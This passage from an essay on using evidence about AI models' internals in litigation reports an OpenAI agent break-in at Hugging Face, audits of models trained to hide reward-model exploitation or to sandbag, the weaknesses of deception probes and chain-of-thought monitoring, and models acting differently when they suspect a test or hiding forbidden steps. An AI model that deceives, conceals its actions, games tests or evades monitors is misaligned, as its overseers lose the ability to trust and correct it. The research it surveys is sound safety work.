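OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the terms. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they disclose, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in the drafting. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them on the questions they studied.

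In a footnote, they report that several OpenAI researchers told them these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. It is unclear from the footnote when the researchers learned this. If they knew in May, the warning had spread well beyond one internal team, and it is harder to understand why the incident leaders had not heard it by July. If they worked it out during the investigation, the footnote doesn't show that OpenAI knew anything more at the time.

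A court could settle this with ordinary evidence, such as the on-call notes of 27 June, the messages between the two groups of responders and the approval for the restart. OpenAI reports that it preserved the storage of the service it took offline on 5 July, so the agents' earlier notes may survive. OpenAI might claim legal privilege over some of what employees told its lawyers afterwards, but messages do not usually become privileged just because a lawyer later reads them.

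### The October dismissals

A dispute about three former employees has made OpenAI's control of the record more controversial. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October.

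OpenAI defended its decision the next day. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the researchers had shared.

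The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They also fear that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

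The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a genuine policy more harshly against people who have become inconvenient. Without seeing the materials, outsiders cannot tell whether either happened here.

METR published its findings in late August, before the October dismissals, so the dismissals cannot have affected what employees told its investigators in July and August. Fear of losing their jobs could now affect what employees volunteer to evaluators or the state. The three researchers may become witnesses in California's case, but nothing published so far shows that any of them saw the warnings of May to July or knows who approved the restart.

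## Experiments that look for knowledge and aims inside a model

Outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked from transcripts of what the agents wrote and did. A transcript can leave out whatever the model did not put into words, so some researchers look for knowledge and aims in a model's internals instead. They first have to decide what would count as a model believing or intending something.

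### What would count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why the usual ways of finding out what someone thinks work badly on a language model. Bets can reveal a lot about a person's beliefs, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. However, researchers with access to the model can read every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation that separates true claims from false ones and that the model uses to produce its text. They set four conditions, and the better a representation meets them, the more it makes sense to call it a belief.

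| Condition | What it requires | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The mark is mostly right about things the model ought to know, such as the capital of France | Other properties can match the truth on the test questions, such as being easy to check online |
| Coherence | "The dose is safe" and "the dose is not safe" get opposite marks, and rewording a claim doesn't change its mark | "Most Westerners believe this" would also give fairly consistent marks |
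| Uniformity | The same method of reading the mark works for cities, numbers and medicines | In one experiment, the mark differed even between positive and negative statements about cities |
| Use | The model relies on the mark to produce its answer | An honest model and a deceitful one would both rely on it, in different ways |

Judging probes by accuracy alone has already misled people. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the test statements included "Penguins can fly" but nothing like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance level.

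Researchers can test whether a model uses the mark by changing it and observing how the model behaves. If they flip the mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and the model then advises someone to take a newspaper out into the rain, that suggests the model had been relying on the mark.

This condition matters most for the chat assistant that agreed to a double dose. A probe might show that the assistant marked "doubling this dose is dangerous" as true while it told the patient the opposite. But the mark could simply reflect the sentence's resemblance to warnings in the training data. If researchers removed the mark and the assistant stopped warning other patients, they would have much better evidence that it held the information and could act on it. They would still have to explain why it didn't do so in this conversation.

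Herrmann and Levinstein accept that current models may have nothing that meets all four conditions. In that case, they think, it wouldn't be very helpful to say that the models believe things.

### What would count as an intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by asking whether the agent would still have a reason to act if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants but would stop if they were certain to grow without her, so she intends to make them grow.

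In symbols, suppose an agent chooses action *a* over action *a′*. Let U(*a*) be how well it expects to do with *a*, and let U(*a′* | *o*) be how well it would expect to do with *a′* if outcome *o* were guaranteed. In the simplest case, the agent intended *o* if:

U(*a′* | *o*) ≥ U(*a*)

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurer pays $10,000 and the garage was worth $4,000 to him.

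| What Bob does | What he gains |
|---|---|
| Burns the garage | $6,000 |
| Leaves it alone | $0 |
| Leaves it alone, but the insurer is certain to pay | $10,000 |
| Leaves it alone, but something else is certain to destroy Alice's car | $0 |

If the payment were guaranteed, Bob would do better to leave the garage alone than to burn it, so he intended to get the payment. If the loss of the car were guaranteed, that would give him no reason to leave the garage alone, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

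The full definition also covers people who act for several reasons at once. Alice might give to charity to help others, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, when no one of these would have been enough. Ward and colleagues compare the agent's actual policy π, its rule for choosing actions, with an alternative policy π̂:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with the outcomes Y fixed as π would have made them]

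Here E[U] is expected benefit, and Y must be the smallest set of outcomes that makes the statement true. Y includes all three benefits of Alice's gift but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives. Researchers fix these outcomes only in circumstances where the agent was trying to bring them about, and they calculate everything from the agent's beliefs.

This definition matches the Model Penal Code's definition of purpose but not its definition of knowledge. Bob knew that the fire would destroy the car, so a court could find that he destroyed it knowingly, like the getaway driver who would have preferred a clear road. A model could therefore pass this test and still have foreseen the harm.

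Researchers can't easily observe the benefits a model expects, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test, which checks whether the agent acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this test agrees with the version based on expected benefits if the agent makes the best choice in every situation and changes course only when it gains by doing so. Language models fit that description only roughly.

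The test works well on an agent that other researchers had trained to play a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin right in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it had never been trying to get the coin. The test also gives a sensible result for GPT-4, which told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin instead, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get the user to seek help.

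Another example with GPT-4 shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused to translate them. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence, which named the explosive, may have made GPT-4 realise what it was translating or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm.

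The same problem would arise in the clinic example. To test whether the assistant agreed with the patient to please them, researchers could tell it that the patient would give it the top rating whatever it said. If the assistant then corrected the patient, it may have agreed earlier to get a good rating. But it might also have corrected the patient because any mention of ratings made it more careful.

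*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a broader measure. Evaluators would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition (acting on its own initiative), commitment over time, and coherence. The average score determines the system's level, also from 0 to 4, and higher levels call for closer human oversight. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts would score about 3.0, or level 3.

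The measure describes how much a system behaves like a planner in general, which is useful for deciding how closely to watch it. It can't show that the system intended a particular harm. Averaging also hides a lack of foresight, the quality a court might care about most. A system with no foresight and full marks on everything else would score 3.2 and reach the same level as the contract assistant. Chiappetta and Mahari call their thresholds provisional and say nobody has yet validated the measure.

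### The hidden-objective audit

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden aim. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues described the experiment in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*.

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers trained a version of Claude to aim for high scores from reward models, even where the scoring was flawed. They first trained it on made-up documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving any recipe a higher score if it included chocolate. They then trained it to act on most of these biases, and finally trained it not to admit what it was doing. According to the documents, reward models gave such admissions lower scores, so hiding its behavior also served the aim.

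An open replication of the experiment helps show whether this produced an aim or only a long list of habits. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a public model, Llama 3.3, in a similar way, but held back five biases that it had only read about. The model exploited those too, which a general aim of pleasing reward models would explain and a list of habits would not.

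Four teams investigated Anthropic's original model without knowing its aim. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the three teams with access to the model's weights and a sample of its training data all identified the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed despite extensive efforts.

The researchers used several kinds of evidence. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into separate features that people can sometimes recognise, revealed features active when the model was considering its hidden aim, even during harmless questions. The researchers also made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, since it had learned to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant. This worked in just 1.2% of attempts. Asking the model to continue a description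 of the assistant's odd behaviour worked in 11.4%.

Success depended on access, but the three winning teams had both the weights and the training data, so the contest can't show which mattered more. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives a partial answer. It describes an AI investigator that solved the same puzzle 13% of the time, and 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were both key to its success.

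The training data was unusually informative here because the researchers had planted the aim with documents that described it. If a model learned to flatter users from their thumbs-up ratings, its training data would contain no such documents. Investigators might find the ratings, but they would have to work out what the model had learned from them.

Results from the open copy suggest that examining a model's internals can still help when questioning fails. After the copy's final stage of training, the methods that had worked on Anthropic's model revealed almost nothing. But one feature was active both when the copy exploited a bias, for example by recommending a film for no reason, and when it read the documents about the biases. The same feature responded to chemistry terms in the original Llama, and Sheshadri and colleagues were not sure that it would have led an investigator to the copy's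 aim.

### Later audits

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a year before Anthropic's contest, that auditors need more than the ability to ask a model questions. The contest's results supported their argument, but a much larger experiment has since made the evidence less clear.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model, by using another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or changed the internals helped less, and one that was supposed to make the models more honest cut the success rate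 to 22.3%, partly because models admitted to faults they did not have.

Looking inside the model with sparse autoencoders helped the investigator find one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 using chat alone. But the investigator found it in 15 runs when it used another model to help write varied prompts. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

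The scoring behind these figures was also lenient, because the investigator could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. That standard is fine for a safety team looking for leads, but it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone.

*AuditBench* narrows the 2025 result. Access to internals gives an investigator more options, but whether those options help depends on how the behaviour got into the model and how well the investigator uses them. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) complain that interpretability researchers often don't compare their methods with simpler alternatives.

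*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of one's abilities. A team from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations prepared five models, two that would sandbag and three that were harmless but had odd habits. The investigators spent up to 160 person-hours on them and classified only one correctly. The main problem was false accusations, as they accused all three harmless models and also missed one of the sandbaggers. When the rules later let them train the models as well, they classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than random guessing would get on average.

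Training was still the best tool Taylor and colleagues had. Training on a single correct example from the test was enough to make every sandbagging model perform at its full ability. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement alone did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging is easier to remove than to prove. Training is therefore more useful to a developer who wants reliable test scores than to someone who needs to show that a model was hiding something.

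Auditing worked better on models that did not try to hide. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an AI investigator identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it openly and accused neither of the two harmless ones. This supports the claim that Anthropic's checks would catch an obvious saboteur, but it gives little reassurance that they would catch a careful one.

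### Probes for deception

An audit may take weeks, whereas a probe can check every answer as the model writes it. Researchers train a probe by recording a model's activations during honest and dishonest answers and finding a pattern that separates the two kinds of answer.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a probe on Llama 3.3, set so that it raised a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations. At that setting, it caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers in tests where, for example, the model concealed insider trading. They still did not consider it good enough to be a robust defence. On a busy chat service, false alarms could easily outnumber real cases, as with classifier flags.

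Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai, who had also worked on the probe, and Neel Nanda raised a more basic objection in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). To measure how well a detector works, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. But a model may give a false answer because it plans to mislead, out of habit or because it is playing a part, and the text often looks the same. Researchers would therefore have to know what the model intended before they could test a tool meant to detect it.

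*Liars' Bench*, by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, tested lie detectors on more than 70,000 answers from four models. The detectors systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially those that nobody could identify from the transcript alone. A probe would be most useful for those lies, since a person could catch the others by reading the conversation.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked into what such probes actually detect. They asked three models to play 15 characters who deny established facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers. Many of the eight existing probes they tried could not reliably pick out the falsehoods. The probes did worst when the true and false answers both followed the same instruction to play the character, so that the instruction itself gave nothing away.

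They then checked whether the probes were detecting something that usually accompanies honesty rather than honesty itself. One check asked the model to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer was in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong answer was in square brackets as instructed, "[11]". A probe that scores "[11]" higher is detecting obedience. A second check made the false answer more likely than the true one, and a third gave the model a character who privately believed something false. Every existing probe failed at least one of the three checks.

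A probe that confused obedience with honesty would give seriously flawed evidence about a company's product. If the company had told its model to reassure customers, the probe might mark a false reassurance as honest because it followed the instruction.

von Klinski and colleagues also built a new probe that passed all three checks. That is real progress, but there may be other things that usually go along with honesty, and nobody has yet checked for those. Their definition of a lie would also surprise a lawyer. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, even when the user has asked it to play a flat-earther. An actor who says the earth is flat on stage is not trying to deceive the audience.

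### What a chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought is much easier to read than activations, and it sometimes contains what looks like a confession. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often it leaves out something that influenced the answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the suggested answer, probably because of the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time.

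In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to take the reward almost every time, but in most of these settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought.

A clean chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a model had no improper reason. An explicit plan is much stronger evidence that it had one, particularly if the model then carries it out. A model is also more likely to write down its reasoning when a task is long or difficult. It can follow a hint without working anything out, but breaking into another company's computers would be much harder without writing down some of the steps. OpenAI's agents wrote down their plans in July.

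A more recent study, *How to train your model organism* (2026), shows how much investigators depend on what models write. It describes models with planted biases in medical reasoning, for example about a patient's race or age. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often an AI investigator without access to its internals found it, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be perfect). Tools for examining the internals did not reliably help. All three helped to find biases about race, but one made biases about age harder to find.

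### When a model suspects a test

Most evidence about a model's aims comes from putting it in a situation and watching what it does. This works less well if the model detects that it is being watched. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that capable models can recognise a test and hold back bad behaviour, so a clean record "is no longer strong evidence of robustness".

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is harmless if the model can recognise tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful aim. Suppose also that the test exposes such an aim 90% of the time when the model does not recognise the test, and that a harmless model always passes. If the model can never recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance of a harmful aim to about 1%. If a model with a harmful aim recognises the test 80% of the time and always behaves well when it does, a pass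 lowers the chance only to about 8%.

The behavioural test of intention has the same weakness, because it also depends on changing the situation and watching how the model responds. A model may change its behaviour because it detects something artificial about a guaranteed outcome, rather than because the outcome is guaranteed.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* suggests training probes to see whether a model's activations differ between tests and real use. If they do, the model has the information it would need to behave differently, even if it has never done so. But noticing a test is not misconduct, since a person can know they are taking an exam without planning to cheat.

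Researchers can learn more by interfering with a model's suspicion that it is being tested. For its 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic suppressed internal representations that seemed connected with recognising artificial situations. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that part of its good behaviour had depended on suspecting a test, although changing a model's activations can also disturb it in other ways.

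Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) gives more direct evidence of what a model was doing. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model took forbidden steps and then apparently tried to hide them. Features that Anthropic associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time, even when the model's written reasoning was ambiguous.

That makes an innocent mistake less likely but doesn't rule one out. Researchers usually name a feature after the kinds of text that activate it, and a feature for concealment might also be active when a model reads a spy novel or considers a security flaw. The evidence would be stronger if the model stopped hiding its actions when researchers switched the feature off, because that would show that the model had been using what the feature represents.

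## Using evidence from inside a model against a company

To prove that a developer acted knowingly, a plaintiff needs evidence about people, and readings from a model can provide it only indirectly. For example, if Anthropic's researchers had switched off the concealment feature and the model had stopped hiding its actions, they would have learned a good deal about the model but nothing about what anyone at Anthropic knew.

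### From a reading to a person

Suppose an expert examines the chat assistant that agreed with a patient about doubling a dose. She finds a pattern of activations that she interprets as an aim to please the user. To use this pattern to show that the company knowingly endangered patients, the patient's lawyers have to prove four things.

| What they must prove | Evidence that would support it | How it can fail |
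|---|---|---|
| Measurement: the pattern was active when the model answered the patient | The same version of the weights, the complete input (including the company's hidden instructions), and a second team that gets the same numbers | The company has replaced the model, or its logs leave out part of the input |
| Meaning: the pattern represents an aim of pleasing the user | The pattern is active when the model flatters people on other subjects, but not when it agrees with them because they are right | The pattern tracks something that often accompanies flattery, such as a friendly tone |
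| Cause: the pattern helped produce the answer | The model warns the patient when the expert suppresses the pattern, but not when she suppresses unrelated patterns just as strongly | The model would have given the same answer anyway |
| Human state of mind: someone at the company knew that the model put pleasing patients above their safety | Emails, meeting notes, testimony, and records of who opened which report | Nobody looked, or the person who looked did not understand the result |

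Doubts about the model compound. Suppose jurors are 80% sure of the measurement, 80% sure of its meaning if the measurement is right, and 80% sure of the cause if both are right. They should then be only about 51% sure of all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which barely meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". They would still have to consider what anyone at the company knew.

Even complete certainty about a model would not show what a company's managers knew. Suppose a developer licenses an exact copy of its assistant to another company. The developer's managers have read a report on the assistant's flattery, while the other company's managers have never heard of the problem. Readings from inside the two copies would be identical, so they couldn't show which managers knew.

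Lawyers can also prove what a manager knew without examining the model's internals. If she had read ten complaints from clinics about dangerous answers, the complaints would be enough to show that she knew of the danger, and the expert's work would mainly help establish what caused it.

### What a reading can prove about the company

A reading is most useful against a company if staff saw it before the harm, because it can then prove notice, meaning that they had received a warning. Lawyers therefore need to show who saw it and when. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that advises on federal evidence rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that a statement offered to prove someone's state of mind depends on that person having heard it. For a probe result, a record that the head of evaluations opened the file on 3 March would be enough.

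A probe's reading doesn't have to be very reliable to be evidence that a manager had notice. If she saw an alarm and believed it, she had been warned, even if experts later find faults in the probe. An accurate alarm is weaker evidence of notice if she had good reason to distrust it.

A reading that an expert takes after the harm can't prove that the company had notice. Suppose the patient ends up in hospital in May and the expert runs her probe in September. If the company has kept the same weights, the result is good evidence of what the model was like in May. But nobody at the company could have known the result in May, because nobody had run the probe yet. Similarly, a metallurgist who examines a burst pipe may prove that it was cracked before it burst, but not that the engineers knew about the crack.

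The September reading may still show what the company could have found out, which matters for negligence and constructive knowledge. To use it this way, the lawyers must show that the method existed in May and that a careful company would have used it. They must also allow for hindsight, because the expert knew which conversation to examine and what fault to look for, while the company would have had to pick this fault out of thousands of possible ones. OpenAI's investigators also had the benefit of hindsight when they searched old training records after the Hugging Face break-in.

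Lawyers may also want to prove what the company was trying to achieve when it trained the model. The best evidence is usually the reward, the instructions to the people who rated answers, and staff messages about them. A reading from inside the model can confirm that training gave the model a certain aim, but the company may have wanted something else, as OpenAI apparently did when it rewarded thumbs-up ratings.

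A model's internals are much better evidence of a company's aim if its engineers deliberately changed them. Orgad and colleagues describe methods for steering a model by adjusting its activations while it runs. Suppose an engineer finds a pattern labelled "reassurance" and turns it up for the clinics' version of the assistant. The record of that change shows that a person made a decision, and the label shows what the engineer expected it to do. Neither shows that the engineer wanted patients to come to harm, but the extra reassurance would be hard to call an accident.

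### When most alarms are false

Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, which is close to what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found for theirs in laboratory tests. Suppose also that one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 answers, the results would be:

| | Deceptive answers | Honest answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
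| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged answers, about 9%, are deceptive. A lawyer who tells jurors that the probe is "95% accurate" may lead them to think that a flagged answer is 95% likely to be deceptive, when 95% is the share of deceptive answers that the probe flags.

The flag is still relevant evidence, because it raises the chance of deception from 0.1% to about 9%. Other evidence can raise it much further. Suppose the assistant had correctly warned another patient about the same dose an hour earlier, and that this kind of contradiction accompanies 60% of deceptive answers but only 2% of honest ones. Because the contradiction is 30 times as common with deception, the odds that the flagged answer is deceptive rise from 95:999 to 2,850:999, a probability of about 74%.

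This calculation assumes that the probe's mistakes are independent of the contradictions. A second probe trained on the same examples would probably make many of the same mistakes, so a flag from both would be only slightly stronger evidence than a flag from one.

How often a flag is right also depends on which answers the investigators examine. If 10% of the assistant's answers to patients who propose a wrong dose are deceptive, a flag on one of those answers is right about 91% of the time. But lawyers can't just assume that 10% rate. Somebody has to estimate it, which is difficult when researchers disagree about which answers to call deceptive.

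As with classifier flags, managers may learn more from the total number of alarms than from any single one. If the probe flagged 5,000 of the 100,000 answers, its error rates would imply that about 4.3% of them were deceptive. But if it wrongly flagged 4% of honest medical answers instead of 1%, the estimate would fall to about 1.1%. Either estimate would be a good reason to investigate.

### Getting the evidence into court

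An expert who testifies in US federal court about what a model's activations mean must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side that calls her must show the judge that, more likely than not, her testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. Rule-makers wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule in 2023 because, as Furman explains, many courts had been leaving these requirements for jurors to weigh.

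Following a 1993 Supreme Court decision, judges also tend to ask about a method's error rate and whether specialists generally accept the method. Acceptance would be hard to show for many interpretability methods because, according to Orgad and colleagues, the field still lacks agreed standards. The error rate depends on the conversations researchers used to measure it, so a rate from laboratory tests may not hold for a medical assistant.

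An expert therefore has a better chance with a narrow claim. She might persuade a judge that a pattern was active and that suppressing it changed the answer, but not that the model "meant to deceive". Her expertise in models also gives her no special insight into what a manager was thinking. In a federal criminal trial, a separate rule bars experts from saying whether the defendant had the required state of mind.

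The rules are less clear when nobody calls an expert. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin finds that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, according to an article abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). A similar problem could arise in the clinic case if a support worker asked the assistant why it agreed with the patient and it replied that it wanted a good rating. If the worker repeated this in court, jurors might take it for a confession, although a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong.

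Furman's committee tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. The draft it published for comment in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. Most commenters who addressed the wording thought that term was too broad. The committee's redraft covers only artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. A judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances.

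A probe would probably count as artificial intelligence under the redraft, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions. The draft commentary suggests that judges would consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent evaluators had tested it, and whether the other side had access to it. These questions would be useful for any probe. Judges would usually exclude a result if nobody could explain how the system reached it, unless an expert could show how the system was trained and that it had a low error rate.

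No version of Rule 707 was in force in early December 2026. In May the committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment and to consult technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) reports that the committee met again on 15 October and heard from a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

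The delay should make little difference to lawsuits about a model's internals. Jurors would need an expert to interpret activations, so Rule 702 will usually apply anyway. Rule 707 would matter more for outputs that seem to need no explanation, such as a dashboard's "deceptive" label on an answer.

### Checking a developer's own analysis

Most interpretability methods need the model's weights and activations, which developers of the most advanced models usually keep secret. A plaintiff can ask a judge to order access, but the company will probably object that the weights are valuable and that a leak would be dangerous. The judge might let the plaintiff's expert work on the company's computers under a confidentiality order, or appoint a neutral expert.

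Without such access, the court may have to rely on the developer's analysis. The developer has a lot of freedom to choose which conversations, probes and parts of the model to examine. Suppose it runs 20 analyses, each with a 5% chance of making the model look honest by luck. If the analyses are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, and the developer can show the court that one and leave out the rest. The plaintiff's lawyers should therefore ask for a record of every analysis the developer ran, including the ones it abandoned.

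The weights alone may not be enough either. Hidden instructions, safety filters and documents that the assistant looked up can change its activations. To reproduce the patient's conversation, the expert needs the whole system as it was that day. If the company has deleted part of it, she can only show how a similar system behaves.

A court could also test the developer's method before relying on it. A neutral expert could prepare several models, some deliberately made to deceive, and ask the company's team to identify which ones those are. Researchers already do this in auditing experiments, and the results have been mixed enough that a judge should want to see how a particular team performs. The court could fairly give the same test to a plaintiff's expert, who also has a reason to find evidence that helps her client.

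### If looking creates knowledge

Suppose two companies sell equally dangerous medical assistants. One runs a probe every month, and its managers read that about 4% of answers to patients look deceptive. The other has never built a probe. After identical injuries, the first company may face claims of recklessness or fraud, while the second may have been negligent at most. For this reason, the second company's lawyers might well have advised it not to build a probe.

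A company that looks inside its model can also fix the problem before anyone gets hurt, which is usually the best way to avoid a lawsuit. Companies are therefore most tempted not to look when they expect to find something expensive to fix. Probes add to the temptation because they produce so many false alarms. If a company records 1,094 flags and only 95 are correct, a lawyer can later present any of the false ones as a warning that managers ignored.

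Wilful blindness limits this strategy. The leading case, *Global-Tech*, concerned a deep fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment* says that Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought a fryer from its competitor SEB and "copied all but its cosmetic features". Pentalpha then asked a US patent attorney to confirm that it could sell its product, without mentioning that it had copied SEB's fryer.

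SEB had a US patent and sued Pentalpha for infringement. It had to prove that Pentalpha knew sales by its customers would infringe the patent, but there was no direct evidence that Pentalpha had known about the patent before April 1998. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that an appeals court found it enough that Pentalpha had "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that a patent existed. The legal news site Mondaq reports that the Supreme Court rejected this standard because a known risk was not enough and because the standard didn't require the company to have made "active efforts" to avoid knowing.

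According to Gordon on Patent Cases' *Induced Infringement* (2011), the Court instead required that the defendant both personally believed the fact was very likely true and took "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". Pentalpha still lost, because the Court found enough evidence in its choice of a foreign model, which would carry no US patent markings, and in its silence towards the attorney.

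*Global-Tech* was a patent case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* suggests that the Court's willful blindness test could apply to all federal crimes that require knowledge. Savage and McCrary (2012), in *The 'New' Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech*, welcome the test as a much-needed limit on a theory that prosecutors were using to avoid proving knowledge.

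A company that declines to run a test will often fall outside this definition:

| What happens | Believes deception is highly probable? | Deliberately avoids finding out? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of running a probe | No | No | Negligence at most |
| A manager sees one flag, which is about 9% likely to be right, and does not follow it up | No | No | Not wilful blindness, though possibly reckless if the harm could be severe |
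| A manager is almost sure that the model deceives patients, but replaces an unreliable probe with a review of real conversations | Yes | No | Not wilful blindness, though selling the model in the meantime may be reckless |
| A manager who is almost sure cancels a test so that nobody has to report the result | Yes | Yes | Wilful blindness |
| A manager who is almost sure hires an auditor but withholds the logs she expects to be damaging | Yes | Yes | Wilful blindness, much as in the fryer case |

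The case is harder when a manager strongly suspects deception but never orders a test. Doing nothing is difficult to describe as an active effort, especially if the test would be slow and costly. If an engineer had offered to run it that afternoon and she had told him not to, her refusal would look much more like a deliberate action.

The person who suspects a problem may also be different from the person who avoids confirming it. An evaluator might be nearly certain that the model deceives patients, while a finance manager unaware of the problem cancels the test to save money. On the individual-scienter view, neither of them is wilfully blind. Combining the evaluator's belief with the finance manager's decision would make the company guilty of avoiding a fact that the manager did not suspect.

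### Duties to test and protection for disclosure

A duty to test would cover many cases that wilful blindness misses. Failing to run the test would itself break the rule, so nobody would have to prove what a manager suspected. If the rule also required a named executive to read the results, the company could not leave them unread, and it would be clear who had received the warning.

Deciding which test to require is difficult. A rule that named a particular probe could soon be out of date, while one that required only "appropriate testing" would let companies choose a probe that rarely finds anything. It would be safer to require tests for a specific danger, such as harmful medical answers, and let companies add interpretability tools as those tools improve. A company could still do the minimum, because requiring it to look for problems wouldn't make it want to find them.

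Legal protection for honest disclosure would give a company less reason to avoid looking for dangers. For example, if a company promptly and fully reported a dangerous result, a law could stop plaintiffs from using the report to prove that the company knew of the danger. But the report may be an injured patient's best evidence of notice, and a company could abuse the protection by reporting a fault and then carrying on as before.

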